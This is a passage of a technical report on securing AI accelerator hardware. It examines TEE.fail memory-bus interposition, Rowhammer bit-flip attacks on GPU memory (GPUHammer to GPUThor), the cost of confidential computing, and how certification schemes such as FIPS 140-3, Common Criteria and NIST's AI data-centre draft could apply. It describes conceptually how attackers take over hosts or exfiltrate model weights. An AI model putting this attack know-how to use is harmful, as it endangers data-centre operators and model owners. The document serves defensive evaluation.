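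Intel says in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) that such physical attacks remain out of scope despite the research. The notice covers fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the newer Xeon 6. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that these attacks are also out of scope for SEV-SNP and that it plans no fix. A software fix also seems unlikely for Intel's current processors, since Intel has indicated to Chuang and colleagues that no update can change how these processors encrypt memory.

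The manufacturers' position is defensible for a company that runs its own guarded data centre, because the attacker needs both physical access to the server and control of its operating system, and few people in such a building have both. The position is much less helpful to a company that rents machines, which pays for a TEE mainly to be protected from the machines' operator. RAND's scale calls for TEEs that withstand physical attack at SL4 and above, so these processors do not meet those levels, regardless of who owns the building.

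Guards alone do not protect owners either, because an attacker could buy a server of the same type, extract its key elsewhere and use that key to make a fake machine look genuine. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only specific processors known to be in secure locations. Some services have instead begun to verify a machine's location, an idea also discussed in export control. A laboratory with its own cluster can easily adopt the stricter method of accepting only specific processors, because it knows every processor it has installed.

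### Good parts in an insecure cluster

TEE.fail shows that a system can be insecure even when its parts are sound. The GPU worked as its manufacturer promised, but the system's security also depended on the processor beside it. A cluster has thousands of such dependencies, and testing each part separately does not check them.

The host's processor deserves the most attention. Before a model reaches the GPU, the confidential virtual machine holds all the sensitive code and data, and it is also allowed to configure the GPU. Gu and colleagues conclude that anyone who breaks into this virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection, and they list twelve papers reporting flaws in AMD's and Intel's confidential virtual machines. An intruder could also use a management controller to reach the GPU's settings or try to replace its firmware. The GPU's signature check should stop unsigned code, but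 the intruder could still use the controller to switch machines off, and confidential computing does not protect against attacks on availability.

Links and networks have properties that no single chip has. The SL5 draft limits how fast data can leave the part of the network that holds the weights. With a limit of one megabyte per second, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 12 days. If an installer adds a second gateway with the same limit, a thief could copy the model in about six days, even though both gateways pass their own tests.

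Approved programs can also leak secrets when combined. For example, one approved operation might select a row from a matrix and another might return a result to the host. A model needs both, and neither reveals much by itself, but a compromised host could alternate them until it had copied every row of the weights. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent it. They suggest that the firmware could enforce an approved order of operations, as the research design Ascend-CC does, or that the developer could merge operations into larger programs and verify that these leak nothing, alone or together.

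Even a small error rate matters in a large cluster. If installers misconfigure one server in 1,000, a cluster of 10,000 will have about ten misconfigured servers, and the chance that it has none is about 1 in 22,000. A sample of 300 servers would probably miss all ten. Reading a server's settings doesn't damage it, so the operator can check every machine.

No standard yet sets out what a cluster-level test should contain. The weaknesses above suggest at least these additions to the tests of individual parts:

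| Part of the cluster | Failure that tests of single parts can miss | Test on the assembled cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Host processors | A stolen key makes an unprotected machine look genuine | Compare every processor and GPU with a list of the units installed; look for extra hardware in the memory slots |
| Management controllers | An intruder on the management network changes firmware or settings | Attempt both from that network |
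| Links between accelerators | The chips support encryption, but someone left it off | Send a known pattern and look for it on the link; try to spy on one GPU from its neighbour |
| Main network | A forgotten or additional connection leads outside | Try to move dummy weights out, through all exits at once |
| Approved programs | Harmless operations combine into a leak | Run them in orders that the developer never intended |
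| Shielding | Cables and doors create gaps in it | Measure radio signals outside the racks while the cluster is working |
| Repairs and restarts | A replaced server comes back with factory settings | Reset and swap machines during the test |

The draft already requires the shielding on racks that hold the most sensitive models to weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion. A manufacturer can demonstrate this with an empty rack, but the result may not hold once technicians have fed power cables, network fibres and cooling pipes through its walls.

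Tests that involve an active attack are harder to standardise than the others. Comparing a list of processors gives the same answer whoever does it, but the result of a search for harmful combinations of programs depends on the searchers' skill. Finding nothing is therefore weak evidence of security, as it is with attacks on smartcards.

### What confidential computing costs

Encrypting everything that passes between processors takes time. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measures how much by running the same work with confidential computing on and off, on one server with eight Blackwell-generation B200 GPUs.

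| Work | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Answering requests on one GPU, with adapted software | Under 1% |
| Answering requests on four GPUs, with adapted software | About 1.5% |
| Answering requests on eight GPUs, with adapted software | About 3% |
| The same on eight GPUs, with very short answers | About 14% |
| Answering requests on one GPU, with standard software | 34% to 39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |

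The GPUs themselves calculate as fast as before, and better software removes two delays. The first comes from the encrypted channel for commands, which adds at least 12 microseconds to each task that the host sends to a GPU. In a test program, generating one token required about 181 such tasks, and the confidential version took 2.4 times as long. When Asad and Grunseid bundled the tasks so that the host could send them all at once, the loss fell to about 4%. The second delay occurs because standard software makes the GPU wait for each token to travel back to the host, which explains most of the worst result in the table.

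The other source of slowdown is encryption on the links between GPUs, which reduces the links' speed by 11% to 18%. Software can reduce this slowdown by sending less data across the links, but cannot remove it. Asad and Grunseid put the loss at about 10% for operations in which all the GPUs pool their results. But in their own measurements, the most important of these operations dropped from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, or nearly 16%.

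Training slows down more than answering requests does because it requires the GPUs to exchange results constantly. At the measured rate, a 90-day training run would take about 100 days. For a laboratory racing competitors, a ten-day delay matters, but much less than losing a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

The low figures warrant caution. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor of confidential computing, and the low losses depend on software changes that a typical user may not have made. They tested a single server and did not measure attestation or startup time. A large training run involves thousands of servers. Asad and Grunseid expect protecting the traffic between servers to be harder than protecting the links inside one machine, and the resulting performance loss is still unknown. They also assumed that the system was secure, but its processor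 is a Xeon 6, one of the families in Intel's notice about TEE.fail, so the setup they measured does not protect against an operator with an interposer.

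## Why a passed test goes out of date, shown by bit flips in GPU memory

An accelerator can pass every test before deployment and later become insecure without changing, because attackers improve. TEE.fail showed this for Intel's and AMD's server processors, but the problem is better measured in GPU memory. Between July 2025 and August 2026, researchers published five attacks that worked on the same graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000, and the number of errors each attack caused is known.

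### Flipped bits and error correction

DRAM, the main memory of computers and GPUs, stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell and arranges the cells in rows. Whenever a program opens a row to read it, cells in nearby rows lose a little charge. The memory recharges every row at regular intervals, about every 23 milliseconds on the A6000. If a program opens one row many thousands of times within that interval, a neighbouring cell can lose enough charge for its bit to flip. Attackers can use this effect, called Rowhammer, to change data they have no permission to touch. Memory makers have responded with a built-in defence that recharges the neighbours of rows that are opened unusually often.

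Error-correcting memory adds a second defence by storing check bits beside the data. Any two valid combinations of data and check bits differ in at least four places. After one flip, the stored bits are one flip away from the correct combination and at least three from any other, so the hardware can restore them. Two flips can leave the bits halfway between two valid combinations, so the hardware can detect the error but not correct it. Three flips can leave them one flip away from a wrong combination, in which case the hardware changes them to that combination and reports the error as corrected.

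Error correction is optional on the A6000. It takes up about 6% of the memory and slowed AI programs by 3% to 10% in tests reported in *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025). Some owners therefore leave it off, and *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that two cloud providers did so by default.

### Five attacks on one card

All five attacks start from an ordinary program on the GPU, without special privileges or physical access. The table gives the number of bit flips with error correction off.

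| Attack | Made public | Flips per gigabyte | What it made possible | With error correction on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | July 2025 | 16 | Ruining a model's accuracy | No effect |
| GeForge | 2026 | 18 | Control of the host, if the IOMMU is off | No effect |
| GPUBreach | 2026 | 45 | Control of the host, even with the IOMMU on | No effect |
| GDDRHammer | 2026 | 758 | Control of the host, if the IOMMU is off | No effect |
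| GPUThor | August 2026 | 114,488 | Control of the host in about a minute | Crashes, and control of the host |

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) calculated the counts in *GPUThor* by scaling up from the parts of memory that each team tested. GPUHammer's 16 flips per gigabyte is based on eight actual flips in four banks (separate blocks of rows). GPUThor produced 57,247 flips in four banks of the same model of card.

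Just one of GPUHammer's eight bit flips cut an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to almost zero. The later attacks targeted the GPU's page tables, which record the memory each program may use. Flipping the right bit there let attackers read and change everything on the card. The GPUBreach team used this access to copy encryption keys and a language model's weights.

Attackers could move from the card to the host. A component called the IOMMU normally limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach. GeForge and GDDRHammer needed the IOMMU to be off, while GPUBreach got past it by feeding false data to NVIDIA's driver.

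With error correction on, GPUThor caused 94 double-bit errors and one triple-bit error in four banks of the A6000, at a rate of about one per hour. Each double-bit error crashes the card. If a restart takes about 20 minutes, as it can in a cloud, an attacker could keep the machine out of service for 5.5 hours a day.

A double error can also do worse than crash the card. Programs keep running for about 10 milliseconds after it, which was long enough to take over the host when the IOMMU was off. The triple error gave the researchers control even with the IOMMU on, because the card had recorded it as a successful repair. They needed four days to find usable errors and then less than two minutes to carry out the attack.

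The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reported such takeovers on four models of card. The underlying paper supports this only for the A6000, because the researchers rented the other three from a cloud provider that did not let them turn error correction on.

### The same card passes and then fails

Suppose a regulator had written a release condition in late 2025 that a card passes if no known Rowhammer attack succeeds with error correction on. The condition would have matched NVIDIA's advice at the time, which was to turn on error correction, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. The A6000 would have passed then, but the same card with the same settings would have failed in August 2026.

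In both years, the most sensitive cells flipped after about 12,300 openings of a nearby row, so the memory had not become weaker. GPUHammer managed about 16,000 openings of each row between recharges, while GPUThor managed up to 110,000. The GPUHammer paper had already put the physical maximum for a bank at about 500,000. The pass in 2025 therefore depended on an undisclosed defence inside the memory chips and on the rarity of flips, but the test had not shown that either was robust.

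Testing a chip with known attacks gives only a lower bound on its vulnerability, and a better attack can raise that bound. Leakage tests partly avoid this problem for side channels, but no equally general test exists for Rowhammer that works from outside the memory chip.

Simple arithmetic could have warned the examiner how fragile the pass was. If flips fall at random, the expected number of double errors per gigabyte is roughly

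$$D = \frac{n^2}{2B}$$

Here $n$ is the number of flips per gigabyte and $B$ is the number of separately protected blocks, about 67 million if each block holds 16 bytes, as GPUThor infers. The number of double errors grows with the square of the number of flips, so GPUThor's 7,000-fold increase in flips over GPUHammer means about 50 million times as many double errors.

| Attack | Expected double errors on a whole 48-gigabyte card |
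|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 0.0001 |
| GDDRHammer | 0.2 |
| GPUThor | About 4,700 |

The formula is crude, but it predicts 49 double errors for the four banks in which GPUThor's flips produced 53. By the same formula, nearly one card in five would have had a double error somewhere after GDDRHammer, so the pass was already doubtful then. A retest of four banks would almost certainly have missed such an error, because the A6000 has 384 banks and the chance of a double error in any given four was about 1 in 500.

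### What is known about data-centre memory

The A6000 is a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that researchers tested 25 GPUs with this memory and found most of them vulnerable. GPUThor caused no flips on several other GDDR6 cards, including newer models. The main data-centre accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips, and none of the five attacks has produced a flip in HBM.

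The evidence for HBM's safety is limited, though. GPUHammer tested four banks of one A100 for 30 hours each, and GPUThor tested one gigabyte of memory on an A30. NVIDIA also saw no flips on cards with HBM2e, the A100's type of memory, according to The Next Web. None of these tests covered the H100 or B200, which use newer HBM. According to the GPUHammer project page, GPU memory is soldered in place, so researchers cannot swap modules to test many samples, as they do with ordinary computer memory.

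Bit flips can also occur in HBM. The GPUHammer paper by Lin and colleagues cites laboratory work in which HBM2 cells flipped after a row was opened about 20,000 times. It also notes that the A100's memory chips correct single errors internally. An examiner who counts no flips therefore cannot tell whether none occurred or the chip corrected them.

The GPUThor paper warns that a triple error on an A100 could still lead to a takeover, despite the card's better handling of faults. Nobody has shown that an attacker can cause such an error on that card.

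When the embargo on GPUThor ended in August 2026, NVIDIA had no complete fix, and a driver update cannot fully solve the problem. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing capacity for scientists, summarised the company's new notice. NVIDIA still recommends error correction, but now together with the IOMMU, monitoring for memory errors and unexpected resets, and a review of who shares each GPU. For higher assurance, it recommends its data-centre products.

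This advice is sensible, but monitoring has gaps. In the GPUThor paper, Lin and colleagues found that the card's count of corrected errors becomes unreliable once it passes a few thousand. A triple error also looks like an ordinary repair, so it does not trigger the card's procedure for retiring faulty rows.

### Expiry, retests, margins and withdrawal

A release condition could deal with new attacks in four ways. The estimates below are for a cluster of 10,000 accelerators and assume GPUThor's test time of one day per bank, with four banks per card.

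| Remedy | Effect on the A6000 | Cost to the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Approval expires after a year | A retest in July 2026 would have renewed it | 40,000 accelerator-days a year, or 1.1% of capacity |
| A new attack triggers a retest | The card fails once examiners can run GPUThor | The same for each retest, at unpredictable times |
| The test includes a safety margin | A large enough margin fails the card in 2025 | Slower work or different hardware from the start |
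| The regulator withdraws approval | The card stops work or loses certain uses | From a change of settings to replacement of every unit |

A fixed expiry date is easy to plan for, but new attacks can appear at any time before it. The GPUThor team told NVIDIA about its attack on 29 April 2026 and published it on 25 August. An examiner who retested an A6000 in July without knowing about the attack would have extended the approval to July 2027. If attacks appear at random times, a one-year approval stays in force for an average of six months after the attack that should have ended it. Shorter terms reduce this delay but multiply the testing required, and testing all 384 banks one after another would already take more than a year.

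Retests triggered by new attacks happen sooner, but only if examiners can get the attack code. The GPUThor researchers plan to release theirs on 15 November 2026, 82 days after the paper. A condition of deployment could require the manufacturer to share such attacks with examiners in confidence during the embargo. Somebody would also have to decide which papers justify a retest, and the count alone would be a poor guide, since GeForge barely improved on GPUHammer's count but turned bit flips into control of the host. Repairs need retests too, because *Not so Refreshing* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a defence against Rowhammer could be turned into a new side channel.

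For a training cluster, the timing of a retest matters more than the lost capacity. A large run needs all its accelerators at the same time, so testing them all at once would stop it for four days. Testing them in rotation over a 90-day run would require about 440 spare accelerators. Testing a sample of 300 would take only 1,200 accelerator-days, but the sample has to cover every model and memory supplier in the cluster because memory chips vary in how many bits flip. GPUThor later tested GPUHammer's method and found 658 flips on an A5000 and about 20 on each of three other models.

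Retesting can also use up the hardware. The A6000 permanently retires a row after each double error and has eight spare rows per bank. At the ninth error, the card reports a fault that qualifies it for replacement. An examiner can avoid this by testing with error correction off and counting how many flips fall in the same block.

A safety margin is meant to cover attacks that nobody has published yet. Suppose the 2025 rule had required a card to withstand 100 times as many flips as the best known attack could cause. The formula gives 0.9 double errors for the whole A6000, so the card might still have passed. With a factor of 1,000, the formula gives about 92, and the card would have failed. Nothing in GPUHammer's results showed which factor to choose, and the actual increase was about 7,000-fold. The record for ordinary computer memory, 550,000 flips per gigabyte, published in 2022, was a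 better guide. GPUThor's worst result, on an A5000, came within a third of that record.

A margin slows the operator's work every day, even if no attack ever comes. On the A6000, error correction alone would add three to ten days to a 90-day job. Lin and colleagues suggest stronger error correction or memory that counts how often each row opens, but buyers would have to wait for new hardware. A margin based on the worst result for any similar memory is still worth having for a laboratory choosing its next accelerator, because the laboratory can use it to reject a weak design before buying.

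Withdrawing approval is the only remedy that protects a cluster already in use, because a failed retest changes nothing while the machines keep running. Replacing all 10,000 accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $300 million, and work would stop until the new ones arrived. Regulators would be reluctant to order this, so approval should cover particular uses. After GPUThor, an A6000 could lose approval for use by customers who share a card or run their own programs, but keep it for an owner who runs only trusted code. That owner would lose little, but a company that rents out shared GPUs would lose much of its business.

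A cluster should not automatically lose its approval because of an error count. GPUThor pushed the A6000 past its replacement threshold within 18 hours, so under an automatic rule an attacker could get healthy accelerators taken out of service by causing errors. The operator should isolate a suspect machine at once, but an examiner should find the cause before the rest of the cluster loses its approval.

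## Which certification schemes could carry over to AI hardware

Regulators could build an approval system for accelerators on the schemes that governments and industry groups already use to certify security hardware. FIPS 140-3 is the US and Canadian standard for equipment that encrypts data. Common Criteria, the scheme behind smartcard certificates, has a European version called EUCC. The Open Compute Project, through which data-centre operators and their suppliers share hardware designs, runs a programme of firmware reviews called S.A.F.E. The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU law on the security of digital products.

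| | FIPS 140-3 | Common Criteria and EUCC | S.A.F.E. | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation boundary | The parts that encrypt data and hold keys | Whatever the maker declares or a shared profile prescribes | Firmware | The whole product, including its software |
| Assumed attacker | None named; four levels of protection | Scored by time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment | Someone who exploits flaws in firmware | Whoever the maker's own risk assessment identifies |
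| Who tests | An accredited laboratory; a government programme reviews its report | A licensed laboratory; a certification body reviews its report | A security firm that the project has approved | The maker, or an outside body for some product classes |
| How long it takes | 17 to 30 months for the H100 | Commonly six months to two years | No government queue; depends on the amount of code | Depends on the class |
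| After an update | The label covers only the validated version | Small changes need a short review, large ones a new evaluation | New firmware needs a new report | The maker must keep fixing flaws for a set period |

### What the H100's certificate covers

At least one current data-centre accelerator, NVIDIA's H100, holds a FIPS 140-3 certificate (number 5446, at Level 2 of four), according to Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*. Corsec is the consultancy that guided NVIDIA through the process, so it had an interest in presenting the result well, but anyone can look up the number on the website of NIST, the American standards institute.

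Level 2 requires a module to show visible signs of tampering, and the laboratory also checks that the encryption works correctly. The maker decides which parts belong to the module, and Corsec does not say where NVIDIA drew the line. If the module contains only the circuits that handle keys, the certificate does not cover the compute cores, the memory or the links to other GPUs. If it contains the whole package, the tests still concern only cryptography. Either way, the laboratory would not have looked for model weights in the chip's radio emissions.

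Few other accelerators seem to be on the way. NIST's *IUT List* of modules under test on 28 November 2026 showed 225 entries, none of them from NVIDIA and none that named a data-centre GPU or a TPU. Makers choose whether to appear on such lists, as NIST's *Modules In Process* points out, so an absence proves little. The parts around the accelerator are better represented. The list includes networking hardware from Amazon and two generations of Hewlett Packard Enterprise's management controllers, and AMD (2025) has published the security policy for a FIPS module in its Genoa server processors. NVIDIA has also submitted a module in Vera, its newer server processor, which had been in review since 16 September 2026 and was still there on 6 November, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. (Sec-certs is an open project that collects data on security certificates.)

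### Queues and updates

The H100's certification took between 17 and 30 months. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* gives 22 February 2024 as the start of testing, and the H100 was still on that list in mid-July 2025 or later. Thales TCT released the validated version of a security module in August 2026. That module's certificate, number 5450, is four numbers after the H100's, and NIST numbers certificates in date order, so the H100 must have received its own by then. NVIDIA was selling Blackwell, the next generation, before the process ended.

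Much of the delay in this scheme is time spent waiting for a reviewer. Once a laboratory has submitted its report and paid a fee, NIST assigns a reviewer as staff become available, according to NIST's *Modules In Process List*. A security module for Amazon's servers spent 377 days at this stage, and sec-certs recorded 329 of those days as waiting before the review began. For an Intel networking module, it recorded 250 days of waiting out of 341.

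The FIPS 140 validation queue fell from 279 modules in February, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), to 198 in September, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 Modules In Process*. NVIDIA's Vera module waited only 22 days for its review after the fee stage. atsec's *Updates on the Automated Cryptographic Module Validation Program at ICMC 2026* (2026) describes NIST's work to automate parts of the process. More staff and better software can shorten a queue, but they do less to reduce the time a laboratory needs to test an unfamiliar chip.

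Updates cause a different problem. According to NIST (2025), a product may carry the FIPS label only while it uses the validated version of the module. If a researcher finds a flaw in the module's firmware, the operator can either keep the certified version, with a flaw that attackers now know about, or install the fix and lose the label until the programme approves the new version. Requiring the label for deployment would therefore block the safer machine.

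How often updates invalidate a certificate depends on which components it covers. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* lists fixes for the management controller and new start-up keys for the host, but no fixes for the GPUs. A certificate covering only the H100 GPU could remain valid after that update because the changes lie outside the GPU. But it would also remain valid after a bad update to the management controller, which an intruder could use to attack the GPU.

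### The missing side-channel test

FIPS 140-3 allows for side-channel leakage tests, but NIST has never specified any. The standard builds on the international standard ISO/IEC 19790, which lists the approved side-channel tests in an annex. For the American scheme, NIST replaced this annex with SP 800-140F, *CMVP Approved Non-Invasive Attack Mitigation Test Metrics* (Schaffer, 2020). That document appeared in March 2020, and a draft revision followed in August 2021.

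NIST has not finished revising *CMVP Approved Non-Invasive Attack Mitigation Test Metrics* (Schaffer, 2021). In its latest notice on the draft, dated 21 January 2025, it said only that development continues. It has meanwhile revised three companion documents. Until NIST defines the tests, its guidance to laboratories places side-channel defences under "mitigation of other attacks", where makers document whatever protection they choose to claim. A FIPS certificate at any level therefore does not prove that a module passed a standard leakage test.

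Finishing the revision would not change this for the H100. The leakage tests in ISO/IEC 17825, the natural candidate to fill the gap, apply only at Levels 3 and 4, according to the standard's scope. A regulator that wanted these tests for accelerators would have to require Level 3 for the circuits that hold keys, or make the tests a separate condition.

### How Common Criteria scores an attack

Common Criteria lets a product's maker state which parts it wants evaluated and which threats those parts resist. A group of users or makers can also write a protection profile, a shared list of requirements for one type of product, so that buyers can compare certificates. EUCC, the EU's common scheme based on Common Criteria, has applied since February 2025. It has two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high", and its certificates normally last up to five years.

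The scheme's most useful idea for accelerators is attack potential, a score for how much an attack demands of the attacker. Evaluators add up points for five factors. A product fails the lowest level of vulnerability testing if any successful attack scores below 10, and the highest level if any scores below 25.

GPUThor, the attack that defeated error correction on NVIDIA's RTX A6000, shows how the scoring works. The points below follow the general table in the Common Criteria evaluation manual, though another evaluator might judge some factors differently.

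| Factor | Discovering the attack | Repeating it with published code |
|---|---|---|
| Time | More than six months: 19 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Skill | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public information: 0 | Public information: 0 |
| Access to the target | Several days: 4 | Several days: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 29 | 8 |

The first column assumes that discovery took over six months, which fits the roughly nine months between GPUHammer's publication and the GPUThor team's report to NVIDIA. At 29 points, the attack would not count against the card even at the highest level, whereas at 8 points the card fails at every level. Since the card is the same in both columns, scores should be dated, just as certificates should.

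The attackers in RAND's SL5 also far exceed the scale's range. The scale's top entries are a team of several experts, more than six months of work and several custom-built instruments. Every total of 25 or more falls into one category, "beyond high", so the scale cannot distinguish a capable university group from a top-priority state operation. A pass at the highest level would be good evidence that the hardware could resist criminals and many spies, but a laboratory aiming for SL5 would have to extend the scale.

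### The smartcard record

Smartcards are the best precedent because evaluators have tested them against physical attacks for decades, using shared sets of security requirements called protection profiles. Bank cards and passports have to stay secure in the hands of people who may want to break them, and so do accelerators that a company rents from an operator it does not trust.

The industry also avoids repeating work by evaluating products in layers. A laboratory evaluates the bare chip first. The company that adds an operating system reuses the chip's results and pays only for tests of the new layer and of how it works with the chip. The company that adds a payment program does the same. AI hardware has similar layers: the root of trust, the whole chip, the server and the cluster.

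Common Criteria evaluations have also missed flaws. In 2024, Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, a side-channel attack that recovered a private key from an Infineon security chip. According to Roche, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest Common Criteria levels. These evaluations had surely kept many weaker chips off the market. But even experienced laboratories missed a leak in a small chip built mainly to protect keys, and there is little reason to expect a better result from a first attempt on a data-centre GPU.

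No protection profile for AI accelerators is in general use. The nearest ones cover security chips and, since 2022, secure sub-systems inside larger chips. The sub-system profile fits an accelerator's root of trust fairly well, and a maker could use it without waiting for a new profile. NVIDIA has some experience with Common Criteria, since sec-certs' *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* records a certificate for software that keeps programs apart in a car's computer. The certificate does not cover any data-centre accelerator, and its level of vulnerability testing requires every successful attack to score at least 14 for difficulty.

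### Firmware reviews and a shared root of trust

The Open Compute Project started S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement) in 2023, partly because each big cloud company was paying for its own audit of the same devices. A device maker hires a security firm from an approved list and lets it read the firmware's source code. The firm publishes a short signed report with the fingerprint of the reviewed firmware and a list of the flaws the maker has not fixed.

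The fingerprint makes this scheme especially useful for accelerators. An H100's attestation already contains fingerprints of its loaded firmware. If the report gave its fingerprints in the same form, an operator could compare them automatically and start a sensitive job only on machines whose firmware somebody outside the company has read. A FIPS certificate lists a version, but the operator still has to find out whether each of 10,000 machines is running it. Updates are also easier to review, because a reviewer who already knows the code can concentrate on the changes.

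Matching fingerprints show that the accelerator loaded the reviewed code, but the reviewer may have missed flaws in it. The maker chooses and pays the reviewer, and outsiders see only the short report. A firmware review also cannot find a Trojan in the circuits or a leak through the power supply.

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chipmakers can build into processors, GPUs and other data-centre chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced it through the Open Compute Project in 2022. It covers part of the hardware and is a design rather than a certificate, but it could make certification cheaper. Anyone can read the code, and the block is small enough for the formal proofs that fail on a whole GPU. If several makers used the same version, one thorough evaluation of its design could apply to all of their chips.

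Each maker would still need its own evaluation of how it connected the root of trust to the rest of the chip. Even a perfect one is of little use if a debugging port elsewhere can change the firmware after the signature check. Each chip would also need its own leakage tests, because identical code can leak differently when different factories turn it into circuits.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act would require

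Of the existing schemes, the Cyber Resilience Act is the closest to a release condition, because a company may not sell a covered product in the EU without declaring that it meets the law's security requirements. These include having no known exploitable vulnerabilities at the time of sale, shipping with secure default settings, and receiving security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years.

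The Act, as adopted in 2024, takes effect in stages. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products, including products sold before that date. The remaining duties for makers apply from 11 December 2027. The published research on GPUThor alone would not have triggered the 24-hour warning, because a laboratory demonstration does not count as exploitation by attackers.

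How strictly anyone would check an accelerator depends on its class:

| Class | Examples in the Act | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Most digital products | The maker |
| Important, class I | Microprocessors and custom chips with security functions | The maker, if it follows recognised standards; otherwise an outside body |
| Important, class II | Tamper-resistant microprocessors | An outside body |
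| Critical | Smartcards and secure elements | An outside body; the EU can make a certificate compulsory |

The Act doesn't list GPUs or AI accelerators. An accelerator with a root of trust has security functions, which suggests class I, but the class depends on a product's core function, which for an accelerator is arithmetic. Even in class I, the maker could assess its own product if it followed recognised standards. The Act applies to products that companies supply to others, so a TPU that Google keeps in its own data centres and rents out by the hour would probably fall outside it, although a customer's weights are just as exposed there as on a purchased chip.

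### NIST's draft for AI data centres

None of these schemes started with AI hardware. The most direct official attempt to do so is *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft that NIST published as SP 800-239 on 27 July 2026, with comments closing on 25 September. The draft compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has a set of security controls, and looks for threats those controls may not cover. It describes supply-chain threats but leaves the supply chain, along with buildings, power, cooling and staff, to a separate project.

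Many of the threats concern hardware. Guo and Tomlinson warn of backdoors in accelerators and servers, and say intense demand has left the supply chain concentrated and poorly secured. They rank firmware attacks among the most serious dangers because malicious firmware can survive a change of operating system or disk. Customers who share an accelerator can also spy on one another or disrupt each other's work. Other threats have little to do with chips, such as poisoned training data, malicious prompts, and customers who copy a model by collecting its answers.

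The draft also describes a three-way trust problem in which customers want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and the operator has to protect the building's machines from both groups' code. A test that satisfies one party may not help another. For instance, proof that the host cannot read GPU memory reassures the model's owner, but that restriction makes it harder for the operator to see what a customer is running.

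The draft lists three security gaps in accelerators. Their hardware, firmware and drivers often lack adequate monitoring, memory that isn't cleared after a job can expose data to the next customer, and Rowhammer attacks, which flip bits in memory, can reduce a model's accuracy. The passage is only one paragraph long, reports no new experiments and names no vulnerable products, so an examiner would learn more from the original research on leftover data and bit flips.

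Silent data corruption is a further threat, and it can occur without an attacker. A defective chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error, and the mistake spreads into the model or its answers. Guo and Tomlinson write that today's manufacturing tests miss many defective chips. They recommend software checks, hardware screening and redundant data, and cite Google as a company that combines all three. Screening is the closest thing in the draft to a physical test of an accelerator. It would fit easily into a buyer's acceptance test, since the examiner only has to run calculations with known answers on every chip.

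The other recommendations are general and include logging, continuous checks of every user and device, roots of trust, TEEs, human approval before a model goes into use, and ways for a training run to survive failed machines. None deals specifically with clearing GPU memory or preventing bit flips. The draft also says that confidential computing ensures that data stays isolated even from the data centre's operators. This claim is too strong because TEE.fail broke that protection on current processors.

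The draft calls for "verification by design", meaning tests, monitoring and compliance checks from the earliest stages of building a data centre, with results that stay up to date. This is the closest it comes to asking for a test or certificate before hardware goes into use. It doesn't specify a test procedure, pass mark, examiner or consequence for failure. Its preference for continuous results is still valuable. Guo and Tomlinson criticise audits that record a system's state at one moment, because AI systems change too often, and the same criticism applies to a certificate issued for last year's firmware.

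The draft is voluntary for private companies, but the law firm Wiley argues in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that the final version may end up in federal contracts, as earlier NIST publications have. More detailed criteria may come from the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 or a framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where Tomlinson works. A workshop that NIST (2026) held in July had talks on all three on its programme.

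### Where data-centre standards fall short

A data centre can also earn certificates for how its operator runs it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examined the most widely used standards of this kind, including ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for federal systems. The analysis assumes a data centre that has one owner and only trains frontier models, so problems between customers who share a GPU mostly do not apply.

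Its main finding is that nobody designed these standards for AI training. Four of the gaps bear directly on hardware:

| What the standards tend to assume | What a training cluster is like |
|---|---|
| Operators can inspect traffic as it enters and leaves | Most traffic runs between accelerators, at speeds that make inspection impractical |
| Backups are one kind of data among many | A checkpoint, the saved state from which a run can resume, is a portable copy of the model |
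| Buyers can press suppliers for better security | Only a few companies make the key hardware |
| Radio emissions matter mainly at classified sites | A foreign state may consider the weights worth the effort |

The Foundation for American Innovation considers the existing standards effective in the settings they were written for. It recommends starting from the strictest set of controls in SP 800-53 and adding an overlay, a supplement that explains how each control applies to accelerators and where a substitute is needed. It also wants operators to treat the management network as one of their most sensitive systems and to vet firmware suppliers.

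An overlay for SP 800-53 is probably the fastest way to get a usable standard, because auditors already know SP 800-53. But auditors mainly examine documents, settings and procedures. They could confirm that an AI laboratory encrypts its checkpoints and keeps management controllers on a separate network, but not whether a GPU's power use reveals the encryption key. An overlay would therefore also have to require laboratory tests of the chips.

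### What carries over, and what does not

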